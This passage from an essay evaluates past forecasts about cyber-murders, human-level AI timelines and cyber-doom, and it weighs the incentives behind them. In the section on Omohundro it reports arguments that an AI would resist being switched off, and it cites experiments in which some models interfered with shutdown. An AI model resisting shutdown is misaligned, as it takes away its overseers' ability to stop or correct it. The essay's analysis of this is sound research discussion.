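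Years without a confirmed murder limit how often such murders are likely to happen, although they cannot refute a forecast that one will happen "eventually". No murder had been confirmed by December 2026, 14 years after IID's first forecast. If confirmed murders happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in 14 years is *e* to the power of −14*r*. This falls to 5 per cent when 14*r* is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/14, or 0.21 a year, which is roughly one murder every five years.

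A rate of 0.21 a year would give about an 88 per cent chance of at least one confirmed murder in the next ten years, so a missed date does not refute the claim that one will happen eventually. But 0.21 is an upper limit, and a rate of almost zero fits the evidence even better.

Much higher rates are hard to reconcile with the lack of a confirmed case. At four such murders a year, for example, investigators would have to be missing about 95 per cent of them. If they missed none, the upper limit on the rate would be about one homicide in two million. The weakest assumption is that the rate is constant. The number of connected devices has grown considerably since 2012, so the danger next year could be greater than the average over the past 14 years.

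### Studies of when AI would arrive

Armstrong and Sotala studied a different question, when somebody would build an AI with roughly human abilities. Researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found 257 predictions about AI in the literature, all made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

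The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

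The researchers had reasons to expect poor results before looking at the data. Earlier research on expertise had found that people judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years may get no feedback during a whole career. IID, by contrast, learned within two years that the murder it had predicted had not been confirmed, and Rasmussen responded by moving the predicted date.

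The best-known finding from 2012, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", and they agreed this was a mistake. They had counted Moravec as both an expert and a non-expert, and Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, as a non-expert. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

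| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

With the correction, the groups look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People working on general AI were the most optimistic, possibly because optimists choose that field. Armstrong thought that every group except "everyone else" still tended to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it does not show that experts are more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived and the predicted dates could only be compared with each other.

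*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding about experts from the same data, so the correction applies there too. It also compared some forecasts with events. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions about the technology of 2009. Armstrong and his colleagues divided the list into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, accepting any that had come true by 2011. In 531 judgements, the volunteers rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest.

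Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil had scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. The difference is a good reason not to let forecasters mark their own work. Rasmussen did so when he said that suicides after online blackmail had already made "death by internet" a reality.

### When experts expected too little

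Many early forecasters expected AI too soon, but more recent forecasts have often underestimated its progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's progress on a test of competition mathematics. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it reached about 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put it at 2.3 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. This gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95, both worse than the score of the imaginary forecaster who was 90 per cent sure of a murder in 2014.

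Researchers' forecasts in surveys have also moved towards earlier dates, though not steadily. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers, most of them in late 2019. As a group, they gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, whereas researchers in a 2016 survey had said 2059. But among the 49 people who answered both surveys, the group forecast for machines that could do every job moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to tell which forecasts were right.

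*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American research organisation. Its writers disclose that AI models wrote most of the draft, which researchers then checked and revised. In the latest large survey they cite, the middle estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The same survey's respondents gave 2116 for the full automation of human jobs. Even with a single definition, a question's phrasing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues concluded that too few forecasts had resolved to check calibration, meaning whether events that forecasters give a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five.

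These results are a reason to be cautious about sceptical forecasts like Ng's, which used the limits of AI in his own time to predict the next few centuries. But they do not support the predictions of hostile machines, because a forecaster can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it will not attack anyone.

### The study closest to machine hostility

Armstrong and colleagues came closest to assessing predictions of hostility in their case study of Omohundro, who had argued that even a chess robot would resist being switched off. They divided his argument into a weak claim, that an AI could develop such drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim almost certainly true but found that the strong claim needed assumptions Omohundro had not defended.

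Armstrong and colleagues used people to test the strong claim that intelligence by itself leads to a desire for power and self-improvement. If the claim were true, most people should show this desire, but many turn down powerful careers or have no wish to become more rational. Anyone who believes it must therefore explain why an AI would be different from these people, or why they too would change if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues also doubted that an AI would have to remove every inconsistency in its preferences. People buy overpriced warranties without losing money to the same trick for ever, so the pressure to become perfectly consistent may be weak.

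They saw some support for the warnings in critics' repeated proposals of easy solutions that turned out to have flaws. This is weak evidence, because a bad objection to an argument does not make the argument sound. Their distinction between "could" and "would" has held up better. In the later shutdown experiments, some models interfered with the off switch, which supports the weaker "could" claim, but they did so much less often after a clear instruction to allow shutdown.

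None of this analysis of the argument produced a score. Zhang and colleagues did ask researchers for a probability of harm, and the median answer was a 2 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The question had no deadline, and nobody could score the answers after human extinction.

### Predictions of "cyber-doom"

Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, examined stories in which a cyberattack destroys power, transport or banking and society then collapses. In 1994, for example, the futurist Alvin Toffler said that foreign attackers could shut down the whole American banking system through computers. Lawson assumed that such attacks were possible and used the history of other disasters to ask whether collapse would follow.

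The bombing of cities in the Second World War was an unusually direct test of one such forecast. In the 1920s, military theorists argued that modern societies depended on networks so fragile that air raids would quickly paralyse them. When New York coped calmly with several power cuts in the 1930s, the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would be different. The wartime bombing killed enormous numbers of people, but there was little panic, and even in Hiroshima survivors restored some electricity within a day.

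Lawson's other cases included the blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada for up to two days and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. New Yorkers directed traffic themselves, and crime did not rise. Lawson found few if any deaths, although there were 11 according to one report. But Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) later estimated from death records that the blackout had caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

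His evidence is therefore strong on panic but weaker on deaths. An attack on household heaters could kill hundreds of people without causing riots or bringing down the government, and under his method it would count as a disaster from which society recovered. In *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States* (2019), Lawson argued that no cyberattack had come close to the imagined catastrophes. By then NotPetya had cost companies an estimated $10 billion, which was serious but left society intact. Lawson was writing about attacks by people on infrastructure, so his findings don't bear on whether machines might develop harmful goals.

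### Who gained from the forecasts

Lawson sympathised with critics who accused security firms and defence contractors of exaggerating the danger out of self-interest, but he set the accusation aside to examine the scenarios themselves. He was right to examine the scenarios first, because a company that profits from a warning may still be right, and security firms see many attacks before anyone else does.

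Incentives help explain the form of the forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala discuss a cynical explanation for why so many people predict AI in about 20 years: that date is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away to protect their careers. A security firm needs customers this year, so a forecast of a murder next year is more useful to it. IID, F-Secure, RSA and Contrast Security all sold protection of some kind, and Gartner sells advice. A frightening forecast brought them attention immediately, and being wrong did them little harm because few reporters went back to check.

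A blogger offered to bet IID $10,000 that its prediction was wrong. At even odds, a company that was 90 per cent sure of the prediction could have expected to gain $8,000. Refusing would not have proved that IID was insincere, because a firm might reasonably not want to be seen hoping for a murder. IID could have taken the same risk more tastefully by publishing a probability.

People on the other side had interests too. Fiat Chrysler wanted the Jeep attack to sound difficult, and AI researchers in the 1970s worried about their funding. The people assessing forecasts are not entirely neutral either. Herley worked for a large software company, and the Mercatus Center, which published Lawson's paper, generally favours light regulation. Armstrong and Sotala worked at institutes concerned about the dangers of AI, although their results gave little support to confident predictions of a date.

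Fame can give a forecast more influence than its evidence justifies. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) traced how public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018, made by famous people who were experts in other fields, affected government papers in the EU, Britain and the United States. AI experts were largely absent from the debate. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos names Stephen Hawking and Musk among commentators with little or no knowledge of AI programming.

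This is a study of influence, so it does not show that the warnings were wrong. Credentials don't guarantee a good forecast either. Armstrong and colleagues compared the distinguished scientists who planned a 1956 AI workshop at Dartmouth College with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in 1965. The scientists had relevant experience and a careful plan, but they badly underestimated the difficulty. Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, was right about many of the obstacles but wrong to suggest that digital computers were close to their limits.

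### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The best defence of a warning that did not come true is that people prevented the harm by acting on it. Programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and others that the repairs had worked. Countries that prepared less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but those countries benefited from software that others had already fixed.

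Anyone who defends IID's prediction of a murder this way has to show that somebody acted on the danger before the deadline and that the action removed an opportunity to kill. The evidence for this is poor. In June 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration urged manufacturers and hospitals to improve security, but the Jeep recall came in 2015 and the big pacemaker update in 2017, so vulnerable cars and implants were in use throughout 2014. If nobody used them to kill, the more likely reason is that few people wanted to kill that way. The repairs may have prevented later attacks, but the researchers who found the flaws deserve more credit for that than IID does.

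A warning can also be justified when the danger was never likely. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An attack with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people would kill ten people a year on average, which is enough to justify some spending on prevention. This is a good argument for taking Hyppönen's warning about burning homes seriously, but it doesn't justify presenting an unlikely event as expected. People also still need rough probabilities to decide which disasters to prepare for, because the number they can imagine is almost unlimited.

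False alarms also do harm. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that constant talk of catastrophe distracts from attacks already happening and helps Russia by making Britain look weaker than it is. Dunn Cavelty, in *Cyber threats*, quotes the political scientist Barry Buzan on the danger of paranoia when the threshold for alarm is too low and of preparing too late when it is too high.

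Forecasters can avoid this problem by stating a warning's condition in advance. IID could have given one probability of a murder by 2020 for the case where manufacturers left known flaws in pacemakers and insulin pumps unrepaired, and a lower one for the case where they repaired them within a year. A judge would then score only the forecast whose condition had been met. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional questions for AI, because a government cannot tell from a single probability whether its actions would change the outcome.
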